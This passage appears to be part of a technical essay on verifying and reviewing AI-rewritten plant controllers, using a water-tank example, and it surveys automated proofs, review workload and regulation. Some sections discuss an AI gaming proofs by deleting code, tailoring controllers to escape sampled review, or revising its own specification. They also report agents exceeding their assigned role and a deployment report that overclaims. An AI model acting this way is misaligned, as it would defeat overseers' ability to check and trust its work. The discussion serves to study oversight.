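Verified re-synthesis uses less of the margin than this general case because a certified controller is a fixed file and need not adapt between handovers. The AI's thinking time also matters less than Eslami and Yu's formula suggests. Their total delay includes the time needed to choose the next controller, and with their constants, a quarter of a second would use up the whole margin. But Hespanha and Morse's result holds for any switching that is slow enough on average, however long each choice took. If the running controller responds to measurements at once, the plant does not become less stable when the AI takes an hour to produce the next controller, though that controller may be out of date when it arrives.

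The greater danger is an AI that installs every small improvement as soon as it finds one. Eslami and Yu warn that always choosing the controller that currently looks best can destabilize a plant. The usual remedy is hysteresis, or switching only when the alternative is better by a clear margin. In Hespanha and Morse's version, a new controller takes over only if its running measure of error is smaller than the current controller's by a fixed factor. They prove that this can keep switches infrequent on average, even with noisy measurements. The tank's owner could similarly require a new controller to cut the expected electricity bill by at least 5 percent.

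### What a check at the handover can guarantee

For limits such as the tank's, it is enough to check that every controller's safe set lies within the specification and that each new controller takes over only when the plant is inside its safe set. The plant then stays within its limits under the first controller, at the handover and under the second controller. The same is true of every later handover, so the argument covers 8,760 controllers as well as two, as long as the world model holds. If all the tank's controllers have the range from 1 m to 9 m as their safe set, the AI can replace them at every reading without risking an overflow.

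The check also keeps the weight on the spring within limits. Each controller's safe set can be the states where its own measure is at most $c$, with $c$ small enough that both sets fit inside the limits. After a controller has run for a time $t$, its measure is at most $c\,e^{-\gamma t}$, so the next controller's measure is at most $\nu c\, e^{-\gamma t}$. This is no more than $c$ once $t$ reaches $\ln(\nu)/\gamma$. The next controller therefore passes the check by the dwell-time threshold at the latest, and often sooner. But the check doesn't ensure that the weight settles, because it could keep swinging inside its limits forever. If the specification requires it to settle, the owner still needs a condition on how often controllers change.

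The artifact view therefore needs amending. A certificate is as good for the 8,760th controller as for the first, but the plant is protected only if someone also verifies the handovers. For the tank, this only requires comparing a reading with two numbers. But it has to happen while the plant is running, unless a proof covers every state the old controller might leave the plant in, as in dynamic controller update. This supports the view of engineers who care more about checking before execution than about being offline.

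Critics who say the whole series must be examined are right about stability. No certificate for a single controller can establish that a series is stable, because $\nu$ compares two controllers, and with re-synthesis one of them may not exist yet. The owner can set values of $\gamma$ and $\nu$ that every future controller must satisfy, or calculate a waiting time at each handover. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) derives such a waiting time from the two controllers involved, for plants whose dynamics are not fully known. But instability is no evidence that the AI is an agent, because the weight on the spring would also diverge if a timer chose when to switch.

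All of this assumes that the specification stays the same or that people approve each change. If the AI can revise the specification, every handover may be safe under the version then in force while the specification drifts. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026) addresses this problem for rules of the form "if this happens, respond like that". Designers protect part of the trigger and part of the response, and the AI can revise only the rest. For the tank, the protected rule might be that the pump starts whenever the level reaches 8.5 m. The AI could add a storm warning as a further trigger or an alarm as a further response, but it could not remove the original rule. The paper proves that this protection holds through every permitted chain of revisions, whatever system proposes them. Keeping the rule does not guarantee that the pump will start, so the method requires a separate statistical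 test of how often the protected response succeeds.

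## Whether re-verification can keep up

Comparing a reading with two numbers at a handover takes almost no time, but proving that the next controller is safe may take much longer. An owner who replaces the tank's controller every hour needs 8,760 such proofs a year. Pek and Althoff's driving verifier starts from scratch in every cycle, but it only has to cover a few seconds of driving. A controller that must be safe indefinitely usually needs a longer proof. Much of that proof may already exist, though, because the new controller often differs from the old one in only a few places. Incremental verification re-checks only what a change affects and reuses earlier results for the rest.

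### What a change to the tank affects

The method needs a record of what each proof step relies on in the controller, the world model and the specification. When something changes, the software looks up the steps that rely on it and re-checks them. If a step's result changes, the software also re-checks the later steps that use that result. It keeps the existing results for all other steps.

The tank's proof rests on the three inequalities from the first section, which need names here:

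- Pump capacity: the pump keeps up with the heaviest inflow, $p \ge w_{\max}$. With the original numbers, $1 \ge 0.5$.
- Upper margin: the water cannot pass the upper limit before the next reading, $H + w_{\max}T \le 9$, or $8.05 \le 9$.
- Lower margin: the pump cannot take the water below the lower limit before the next reading, $L - pT \ge 1$, or $1.9 \ge 1$.

| Change | What the software re-checks | Result |
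|---|---|---|
| Pump starts at 8.5 m instead of 8 m | Upper margin | $8.55 \le 9$ holds |
| Heaviest inflow rises from 0.5 to 0.8 m per hour | Pump capacity, upper margin | $1 \ge 0.8$ and $8.08 \le 9$ hold |
| Heaviest inflow rises from 0.5 to 1.2 m per hour | Pump capacity, upper margin | $1 \ge 1.2$ fails |
| Upper limit falls from 9 m to 7 m | Upper margin | $8.05 \le 7$ fails |

The AI can repair the last case by starting the pump at 6 m, which gives $6.05 \le 7$, and the software again re-checks only the upper margin. If the tank level is above 7 m at the time, the handover needs its own proof, as before. With an inflow of 1.2 m per hour, no new switching point can help, because changing the switching points doesn't change the pump's capacity.

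If the AI replaces the three-line rule with a day-ahead planner, all three inequalities become useless. But the proof also contains limits on the tank's level that hold whatever program runs the pump. In six minutes, the level can rise by at most 0.05 m and fall by at most 0.1 m. A proof for the planner can reuse these limits.

All of this relies on the record being complete. Suppose a technician saves the level sensor's battery by taking a reading every two hours instead of every six minutes. The lower margin then fails, because $2 - 2$ is 0 and the margin must be at least 1. If the record for that step lists the switching point, the pump rate and the limit but not the reading interval, the software will reuse the old result and approve a controller that can empty the tank. A sensible precaution is to use incremental methods only to find the new certificate, and to have the small trusted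 checker check the whole certificate each time. A gap in the record then wastes time but doesn't let an unsafe controller through. This works as long as a complete check fits into the re-synthesis interval.

Large programs need a similar structure, and proof engineers usually get it by giving each function a contract, which states what the function requires and what it guarantees. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) applies this to a widely used compression library. Each theorem covers the body of one function and assumes the contracts of the functions it calls. If a programmer rewrites a small function and it still meets its contract, its callers' proofs still hold. That matters because the largest proof, for the function lzma_decode, is 183,268 lines long. If the contract has to change, every caller's proof may fail. ARIA's planned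 database is meant to avoid re-checking whatever a change doesn't affect. Its success will probably depend on how well people or AIs draw the boundaries between components.

### Networks, probabilities and encryption code

Engineers have used these ideas on live systems for years. In 2013 Ahmed Khurshid and colleagues described VeriFlow, which checks changes to a computer network before they take effect. It was built for networks in which a central program directs traffic by sending forwarding rules to the switches, and it intercepts each rule on the way. VeriFlow sorts packets into classes so that each switch handles all packets in a class the same way. A new rule usually affects few classes, so VeriFlow retraces only their paths and looks for faults such as loops, in which packets circulate without arriving. In the team's experiments, this took a few hundred microseconds per rule. A change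 that affects many classes, such as a broken link, takes longer to check.

Marta Kwiatkowska, David Parker and Hongyang Qu published an incremental verification method for probabilistic models in 2011. The medical service of Calinescu and colleagues shows how such a method can reuse earlier results. Its probability of a failed alarm was $0.9985 \times (0.12 \times 0.04)$, where the first number depends on the analysis and the last on the alarm service. If the analysis becomes less reliable, the verification software can reuse the product in brackets, but if the alarm service does, it has to redo both multiplications.

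Real models also contain loops, for instance when a service retries a failed step. States that can lead back to one another have to be solved together, so Kwiatkowska, Parker and Qu split the model into groups of such states and recompute only the groups that a change can affect. This saves little computation when most of the states fall into a few large groups, as may happen when a robot can wander back and forth across a map.

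Amazon took a simpler route with s2n, its open-source code for encrypting internet connections. *Continuous Formal Verification of Amazon s2n* (Chudnov et al., 2018) describes proofs that rerun automatically at each change to the code, with little or no work for the developers. This is possible because the proof tools need no human guidance, and people mainly have to step in when a change breaks the proof script. The example is encouraging for re-synthesis because programmers change the code without planning for the proof. But they change it at the pace of a software project, and a failed proof only delays a release, whereas the tank keeps filling while the AI looks for a proof.

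### Rule lists that a language model repairs

The system built by Arya and colleagues comes closest to testing the whole cycle. Its manager program reuses a stored rule list if the list passes verification on the new map, and otherwise has a language model write a new one. Verifying a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds, while generating a new one took 808 seconds, about 300 times as long.

Most of that time goes into repeated attempts. The language model writes a list, PRISM checks it on a few maps, and the model receives a report on the worst failures. In one case the agent had to avoid a moving obstacle with a probability of at least 0.7, but an early list achieved only 0.187. The report identified a position where the list allowed a step down even though the agent could slip sideways into the obstacle. It listed the rule responsible and the risk of each possible move. It omitted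 the best move so that the model would not memorise the answer for that square. The model then added a condition that excludes risky moves wherever the rule applies.

With this feedback on why a proof failed, Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote lists that passed on 91.3 percent of the random test maps. When it could start again just as often but got no feedback, its lists passed on 77.0 percent, hardly better than the 76.2 percent for its first attempts.

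If the tank were as simple to model as these maps, an hourly schedule would leave plenty of time, since 808 seconds is under 14 minutes. A six-minute schedule would work only when a stored controller passes, which happened often in the experiments. With three seed lists in the library, the manager reused a stored controller in about 85 percent of runs in hand-chosen sequences and about 95 percent in random ones. In the hand-chosen sequences, it requested a new list 13 times and got a verified one nine times.

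At every map size the researchers timed, PRISM computed a strategy for a single map faster than the language model wrote a list. The list saved time overall only after it had been used on about nine maps of 10 by 10 squares or three of 14 by 14. But checking a finished list is easier than searching for a strategy, because the list has already ruled out most moves. In a long game of Pac-Man, the full model of the game was too large to build, but PRISM could still check the model restricted to the list's moves, which had 14.1 million states.

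The approach failed on longer Pac-Man games. A rule list passed only if the worst-case probability of the ghosts catching Pac-Man was at most 56 percent. In trials, the manager served every game up to length 20 but none of length 25 or 30, where all 13 attempts to generate a new list failed. PRISM can compute strategies that meet the requirement at those lengths, so the failure came from the language model rather than the checker. An owner who plans for the median of 808 seconds should also plan for a search that never succeeds. The manager postpones a run when this happens, but the tank has to handle rain when it falls, so it needs its verified fallback.

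### New constants for an old program

A controller doesn't need to be rewritten if changing its constants is enough. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had a language model write game-playing programs in Python and separated each program's structure from its constants. In Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes, the program kept the bird alive for the full 20,000 steps of the test after 20 calls to the language model.

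The researchers then changed the game's physics in eight ways and ran three such programs unmodified. All three still survived with stronger gravity, with air drag, with a narrower gap and with gravity that increased in mid-flight. In the five cases where a program failed, a search adjusted only its constants. Three of the five recovered completely, and the other two improved but still crashed before the end. When gravity pointed upwards, new constants were not enough because the program needed a different structure.

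The same division applies to the tank. A stronger pump needs a different lower switching point. If the owner moved the controller to a tank that drains by itself and uses a pump to refill, no choice of switching points would work, because the rule starts the pump when the water is high.

Ahmed and colleagues tested their controllers but proved nothing about them, so a bird that survives 20,000 steps might crash on the next one. For the tank, however, refitting combines well with proof. An AI can find promising switching points by trial and error in a simulator, and checking the three inequalities then takes very little computation and shows whether those points are safe in the world model.

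The experiments also show a risk of frequent rewriting. In the team's Atari games, the language model revised the program itself after every game. Over 360 games, 72 percent of the scores were below the run's best score so far, and 28 percent were more than a quarter lower than the previous score. The researchers therefore kept the best program from each run. A tank owner who always installs the newest certified controller would not have this protection, because the certificate covers only safety, and a safe controller can still perform worse than the one it replaces.

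### Choosing among controllers proved in advance

Another option is to do all the slow proofs beforehand. In *Runtime Interchange for Adaptive Re-use of Intelligent Cyber-Physical System Controllers*, Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2021) worked with a small autonomous racing car. Other researchers had verified that its neural network would steer it around a track without hitting the walls. Pearce and colleagues asked how to keep using such a controller when the requirements change, for example because pedestrians walk onto the track.

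They combined controllers into three groups, for normal driving, caution and stopping. Each group has a policy, a small timed state machine that defines when the group is fit for use. Normal driving, for instance, becomes unfit as soon as the laser scanner finds anything within 1.2 units ahead, and becomes fit again only after six clear readings in a row, which prevents sensor noise from switching the car back and forth. At every step, an automatically generated manager picks the output of a group that meets its policy. It can also freeze a controller when unsuitable readings would corrupt the controller's internal state.

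The original controller never crashed with a single car on an empty track, but its crash rate was 30.8 percent with one pedestrian and 53.0 percent with two. The managed car had no crashes in any of these settings, over 1,000 trials each. With three cars and two pedestrians, the manager reduced the crash rate from 85.5 percent to 0.6 percent. Pedestrians walking into cars caused most of the remaining crashes, but the cars caused some. Pearce and colleagues concluded that a track this busy needs further controllers and policies. The manager ensures that each command comes from a group within its policy, but the policies may not prevent every crash.

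Switching takes very little computation. The manager added 2.2 percent to the controllers' own computing time, and its work grows only in proportion to the number of policies. Re-verification keeps up because none is needed during operation, but the designers must know every operating mode in advance. Pearce and colleagues left open what the car should do in a mode nobody foresaw, and whether a new policy can be added without building a new manager. For the tank, this approach could cover dry weather, ordinary rain and storms, but not a new pump that the owner buys later.

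### The falling price of a new proof

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published a much larger demonstration of automated proof. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

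Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the project avoided writing specifications by hand. Many open-source projects already have fuzz harnesses, short programs that feed a library random data to make it crash. The project went through the following steps for each of 239 harnesses:

1. It compiled the harness and the library into one program for a RISC-V processor, with extra checks that turn memory errors into crashes.
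2. Software combined this program with formal models of the processor and of Linux, and generated a theorem that the program finishes without crashing for every input smaller than 64 MB.
3. Claude wrote a proof, and the proof assistant Rocq checked it.
4. If Claude found a real bug, it patched the library, and the software generated a new theorem for the patched version, which Claude then had to prove.

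An AI allowed to patch a program could make the theorem easier to prove by removing any code that might crash. The project therefore penalised patches, gave credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every patch.

A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction for a program of 18,000 instructions, the size given in OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reported a total of 180 million lines. No team of people would write that much. The usual benchmark for human effort is seL4, a small operating-system core that took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. But the seL4 proof covers what the system is supposed to do, while most of the AI-written theorems cover only the absence of crashes and memory errors.

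The project is strong evidence that a first proof now takes little effort, but weaker evidence that re-proving does too. Claude had to prove a regenerated theorem after each patch, and Lim and colleagues list the reuse of proofs across shared components and the cost of AI computation among the problems still to solve. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026), which uses AI to build assurance cases for C libraries, gives guarantees for one version of the source code and one build configuration, so every later version needs at least some new checking.

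Memory safety in software is also easier to prove than the safety of a water tank. The processor follows a published standard, so a formal model of it can be nearly exact, but the tank's rainfall figure of 0.5 m per hour is an estimate. The tank's pump can also wear out, unlike a compiled program. Each plant needs its own limits, whereas "never crashes" means much the same for every library. Each software proof covers a program that reads a bounded input and stops, but the tank's controller has to keep working for as long as the tank holds water. The brake and coolant proofs of Kabra and colleagues are more relevant to plants, but they covered far fewer cases, and people had already written down the physics.

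### Assumptions that no proof re-checks

Lim and colleagues object that a fuzz harness usually tries only one way of using a library. In their example, a small library reads data in pieces. The harness opens a 64-byte stream, reads from it once and closes it, and a proof can show that this never crashes. But if a program reads 40 bytes and then asks for 40 more, the library limits the second request to the size of the whole stream instead of the 24 bytes that remain, and reads 16 bytes past the end. The proof is correct, but it assumes a single read, as in the harness, and most real programs read more than once.

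Lim and colleagues wrote broader harnesses for 29 of the libraries. These harnesses call a library's functions in any order the documentation allows. On average they use 89.3 percent of the functions, compared with 22.1 percent for the old ones, and ordinary testing with them revealed new bugs. Proving them is harder because the proof must cover every possible sequence of calls. It needs a statement that remains true after each call, much as the tank's level remains in its safe set after each reading. Lim and colleagues published the harnesses as open challenges and concluded that the bottleneck is now deciding what to prove, rather than how to prove it.

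Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, reach nearly the same conclusion from commercial verification work. They were responding to a post by the head of Anthropic's Claude Code, who had Claude formalise a software kit and got 16 proposed fixes from a couple of short prompts. They welcome this as a way to find bugs but don't think it establishes that the code is correct. The software a proof relies on can also fail. The essay *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how random tests of a compression program verified in Lean uncovered a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which the proof didn't cover.

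More complete specifications are possible. According to OpenNET, Anthropic also used AI to prove that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to the published standard for that compression format. But that standard was already written, whereas someone has to keep a plant's specification and world model up to date.

Reusing proofs makes it easy to overlook an outdated world model. Suppose a town paves the fields above the tank, and the heaviest inflow rises from 0.5 to 1.2 m per hour, but no one updates the world model. Every hour the AI submits a new controller. The software finds the inflow bound unchanged since the last proof, so it reuses the result that six minutes of rain add at most 0.05 m. Each certificate is valid for the model, but the tank overflows in a heavy storm because incremental verification responds only to changes in the files.

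Proving everything from scratch would give the same wrong answer, because the new proof would start from the same 0.5. But when people wrote the proofs, an engineer who spent three days on one might have asked where the number came from. Automatic reuse removes that opportunity, though an owner could restore it by giving each assumption a source and an expiry date, so that a bound based on ten-year-old rain records counts as changed until someone measures again.

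A monitor can catch some outdated assumptions sooner. The tank's inflow monitor, which compares successive readings, would detect the extra water from the paved fields in the first heavy rain. It would not detect a level sensor that has slipped and now reads 10 cm too low, because a constant error doesn't change the differences between readings. To find that error, someone has to check the level at the tank with a measuring rod.

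## Whether people can review each new controller

Someone has to read a new controller every time the AI writes one. This takes longer than checking the tank's level sensor with a measuring rod, which takes a few minutes and may be needed only once a month. Suppose the AI rewrites one pump's controller to make the pump slightly cheaper to run, and an engineer needs two hours to read each new version, compare it with the previous one and decide whether to approve it. Daily re-synthesis then requires two hours of review a day. Hourly re-synthesis requires 48 hours a day, or 17,520 hours a year, which is full-time work for about ten engineers.

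Review also delays each new controller by at least two hours, and hiring more engineers doesn't shorten the delay. The tank's owner can usually accept this. If a storm warning comes ten hours ahead, eight hours remain after the review, enough for the pump to lower the level by at least 4 m. The BMW in Pek and Althoff's experiments had 50 milliseconds to check each path, so no number of reviewers could have approved its paths one by one.

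The simplest way to reduce both burdens is to read faster. At five minutes per controller, hourly re-synthesis needs only two hours of review a day, but the value of that review depends on how much a reviewer notices in so short a time.

### More code than people can read

The best evidence comes from software companies, where AI already writes more than people can easily read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief wanted to double the number of merged pull requests within a year. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting them. The average active developer opened 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer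 had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have been able to read only a fixed number carefully, and they approved nearly all the extra ones without comment. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer.

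Even so, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems fair, because if the lost reviews had been stopping many obvious failures, developers would probably have undone more changes.

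The lost reviews may still have been useful. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the company may have labelled mainly safer changes as AI-written. Someone also has to notice a fault before anyone undoes the change, and that becomes less likely as fewer people read the code. The study did not measure outages, hidden defects or how hard the code will be to maintain.

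If output doubles while the share of bad changes stays the same, the number of bad changes also doubles. At this company, the number of changes that each developer undid grew about 1.4 times. A software company can often restore the old version within minutes, but a tank owner can't undo an overflow. The owner should therefore care about how many bad controllers to expect in a year, rather than what share of the 8,760 they make up.

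*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines 2,135 code repositories at 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. The review rate for pull requests with no trace of AI held steady at about 80 percent, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell much more. By June 2026, they were at 36 percent of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46 percent for the others, which probably include some AI-written code that left no trace. An owner who counts only signatures could easily miss such a decline, because the records look the same whether someone read a controller for two hours or approved it at a glance.

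### How often people say yes

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of these requests. This figure alone is weak evidence of how carefully they review, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval.

Anthropic had a research vendor test 1,053 paid professionals. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the professionals, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command came early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands, regardless of session length.

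The result may be too pessimistic for the tank, because the testers knew they had nothing at stake, and an engineer who will have to explain an overflow has more reason to pay attention. Anthropic also published the numbers to justify letting the classifier replace most permission requests, though it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. But the decline over a session is a bad sign for any schedule in which the same person must answer the same question repeatedly, and a tank with hourly re-synthesis would reach its fiftieth request on the third day.

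Users behave differently when the agent presents a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39 percent of plans. Some of this may be because plans are more often wrong, or because people have stronger preferences about them. But it is also consistent with people paying more attention to a question about what they want than to a technical step. The tank's owner may approve an upper switching point of 8.4 m without thinking, yet have a clear opinion on whether the tank should stay fuller this winter.

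### Two drives on Mars

A much slower schedule gives reviewers a better chance to check the AI's work. On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove along routes that Anthropic's Claude had planned. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer the rover live. Normally, human planners choose waypoints, send them to the rover, and see the result only later. The rover steers itself around obstacles between waypoints.

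Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave Claude data and lessons from years of driving. Claude studied images taken from orbit, built each route from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its own waypoints. It wrote the result in the language JPL uses for rover commands.

JPL then ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, including the rover's predicted positions. Engineers also reviewed the routes and made minor changes. In one narrow corridor, pictures taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on both sides more clearly, and the rover's drivers divided that part of the route more finely. The rover covered 210 m on the first drive and 246 m on the second, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance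 Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Neither account names the person who gave final approval, but people at JPL reviewed and changed the plans before anything went to Mars.

The rover review was useful because the reviewers knew something that the AI didn't. They could also draw on human planners' 28 years of experience with Mars driving, and the rover could stay parked until they finished. Similarly, a tank engineer who has heard the pump rattle knows something that an AI given only numbers doesn't. But the engineer would have to check 24 new controllers a day against that knowledge, and rain could keep falling during each review.

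The arrangement could also make human review less effective. JPL's engineers expect Claude to halve route-planning time, which would let them fit in more drives and so give them more routes to review. Anthropic also counts operators spending less time on training as a benefit, but operators who have planned fewer routes by hand may be worse at spotting a bad one.

### A sorting line rebuilt by AI agents

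*AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen wrote, installed and later revised a control program for real machinery. The equipment included a conveyor, a small robot arm that picked objects off it, a camera and two light sensors. One agent was responsible for the robot, one for the camera and one for the program as a whole. An operator supplied a file describing the task, and ChatGPT passed messages between the operator and the agents. The finished program ran on a small separate computer and followed fixed rules, so no language model decided when the robot moved.

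The agents first wrote a program that put cubes into three storage places in turn. They then added the camera so that the program could sort objects by colour or shape. In a further revision, the robot picked up only cubes and let everything else pass. All the programs worked in the recorded trials, but the agents had only tests and their own checks, not formal proofs. Liu and colleagues report four kinds of problem that the agents had not dealt with by themselves.

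Liu and colleagues could see two design changes between versions in the code, but the records did not explain either. The program waited while the robot moved in the first version, kept reading the sensors during the movement in the next, and waited again in the last. This matters because a program that waits may not notice another object arriving. The agents also moved the check for a full storage place from the main program into the robot's software.

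The agent in charge of the whole program wrote the code for the robot's movements itself, although its instructions left this to the robot agent. It handed the work over only after an explicit reminder.

The same agent also misdiagnosed a fault. When messages from the sensor module kept failing their error check, the agent suspected wrong communication settings. After being asked to look at the raw data, it found that its own program was reading only five bytes of a six-byte reply. Liu and colleagues do not say whether this request and the earlier reminder came from the operator or from ChatGPT.

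The last problem was a claim in a deployment report that went further than the evidence. The program did not read the sensors while it analysed a camera image, but the report concluded that it would still detect every object because it sent the conveyor a stop command first. The code confirms the order of the commands but not how long the belt keeps moving. If the belt ran on for one second at 100 mm per second, a 50 mm cube could pass the pickup sensor in half a second without being detected. Because the program matches each arrival to the oldest camera result in its queue, it would then sort the next object by the missed cube's colour, and every later object by the colour of the one before it.

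A proof checker would have helped with this last problem by rejecting the conclusion until the agents added an assumption about the belt's stopping time, which a person could then have tested with a stopwatch. But it would have accepted all the design changes unless the specification required the program to keep reading the sensors. The finished code also doesn't show that one agent did another's work, so a reviewer would have to read the agents' logs as well, and two hours may not be enough for that.

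These problems came up over a handful of versions, and researchers were studying each one. At 24 versions a day, software could still list every difference between consecutive controllers, but an engineer would have little time to ask the reasons for them.

### Reviewing less than everything

An owner could let the proof checker verify each new controller and have people read only changes to the specification and the world model, where the checker can't help. This fits Ammann's expectation that trust will rest increasingly on specifications. The records that incremental verification needs already show which assumptions have changed, so the software can send those changes to an engineer.

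The workload then depends on what the AI may change. In the tank's hourly arrangement, the AI changes only the switching points and the schedule, so an engineer might do a few reviews a year, such as when the owner buys a pump or the water authority sets a new limit. In the daily arrangement, the AI also sets the expected inflow. If an engineer spends 20 minutes a day comparing that figure with the forecast and the rain records, the reviews take about 120 hours a year, which is manageable.

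The weakness is that nobody reads the controllers. If the AI moves the upper switching point to 8.95 m, which leaves no room for sensor errors, no engineer finds out, because the specification and the world model stay the same.

Sampling would find some of these cases. Suppose an engineer reads one randomly chosen controller a day, which takes two hours. If the AI has started using 8.95 m in every controller, and the engineer has a 50 percent chance of recognising the problem each time, finding it takes two days on average. At the 13.6 percent success rate of Anthropic's testers, it takes about a week. It may take longer in practice, because an engineer who thought 8.95 m was fine one day will probably think so again the next.

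Sampling offers almost no protection against a single bad controller. The engineer has a one in 24 chance of reviewing it, and unless the owner holds it until the review is finished, it will already have run for its hour. Sampling is better at finding mistakes that the AI makes repeatedly. This only works if the software chooses which controller to review after the AI has submitted it. Otherwise, the AI could prepare a careful controller for the engineer and careless ones for the other 23 hours.

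An owner could combine the two methods with little more than two hours of work a day. That is probably the best use of one part-time engineer, though the engineer would still leave most controllers unread.

### Approving changes in advance

Engineers can also approve a range of controllers before the AI writes any of them. For the tank, they might allow any lower switching point from 2 m to 4 m and any upper one from 6 m to 8.5 m. They only have to check the extremes. With the original pump and inflow, the water can rise no higher than 8.55 m and fall no lower than 1.9 m before the next reading, both within the limits. If the switching points are set in steps of 1 cm, this one review covers 50,451 controllers.

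Medical regulators already work this way. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows manufacturers of AI-enabled devices to include a predetermined change control plan when they apply to sell a device. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe:

- the changes the manufacturer intends to make
- how it will develop, test and introduce them
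- what effect they are likely to have.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make each change in the plan without a new application. A change can still fall outside the plan. The guidance also explains when a modification requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

If the tank were a medical device, its plan could list the two ranges and require a certificate and a simulator run for each new pair of switching points. The plan would also have to address side effects, such as wear on the pump. The AI could then install a new pair every hour without asking anyone, but it could not replace the three-line rule with a day-ahead planner unless the owner had already described the planner and how to test it. This would exclude much of what makes a frontier model useful, since its best ideas may be ones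 nobody planned for.

The approach is spreading. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of medical device regulators has finalised principles for such plans. The rules for generative AI are less settled. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August asking for views on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI before they go on sale and how to monitor them afterwards.

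The EU AI Act has a similar rule. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". But for a system that keeps learning after it goes on sale, a change is not substantial if the provider specified it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. An unplanned change is substantial only if it affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose.

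Moving the tank's switching points within the documented ranges would therefore need no new assessment. Adding a day-ahead planner that had not been foreseen might not need one either, if the system still met all the requirements, so the EU rule could be more permissive than the FDA's. Using the tank as a fire reserve would be more likely to count as a substantial modification, because it would give the system a new purpose.

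The Act might not apply to the tank. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, but a fixed three-line rule may not be an AI system in the Act's sense, though the AI that writes the rule surely is. The artifact view and the agent view disagree about whether the hourly controllers are separate products or changes to that AI system, and under the Act the answer would have legal consequences.

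None of this is in force for high-risk systems yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that the amendments postpone the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028. The EU AI Act's *Article 96* requires the European Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification, which were still in preparation in June. They are needed because the definition is vague enough to leave companies uncertain, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*.

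The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates learned AI from learning AI in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, a non-binding strategy document dated August 2024 according to an FAA (2024) presentation. Learned AI stays fixed while the aircraft is in service. Its designer may collect flight data, train a better version on the ground and install it, but each new version has to go through safety assurance. The FAA notes that this limits how often designers can update it. Learning AI keeps changing in service, so nobody can qualify each version, and the assurance has to cover the learning process. The FAA regards this as a research topic that may require new regulations, such as recurrent certification.

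Hourly re-synthesis doesn't fit well as either learned AI or learning AI. Each tank controller is a fixed file, and the proof checker examines every version, which suggests learned AI. But the FAA also distinguishes the two by whether an algorithm is under its designer's direct control or adapts in the operational environment. An AI that rewrites the controller every hour from the latest readings is closer to learning AI by that description.

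If the tank's controllers counted as learned AI, the owner would need safety assurance for 8,760 versions a year. The FAA's distinction makes no exception for planned changes, but the roadmap calls for methods proportional to the revision. A certificate and an automatic test might be enough assurance for moving a switching point by half a metre, if the regulator accepted them. The owner would have no established route to approval if the controllers counted as learning AI.

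Approving a range also means approving every order in which the AI might use the controllers in it. Suppose the engineers had allowed lower switching points up to 6 m and upper ones from 5 m, so that the two ranges overlapped. With the water at 5.5 m in the heaviest inflow, a controller with switching points at 2 m and 5 m starts the pump. An hour later the level is 5 m, and a new controller with switching points at 6 m and 8 m stops it. After another hour the level is back at 5.5 m, and the AI can switch back to the first controller, which restarts the pump. If this repeated, the pump would start 12 times a day, although neither controller would do this alone. With the original ranges, the water has to fall by 2 m before the pump stops and rise by 2 m before it starts again. This cycle takes at least six hours, so the pump can't start more than about four times a day, whichever controllers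 the AI chooses.

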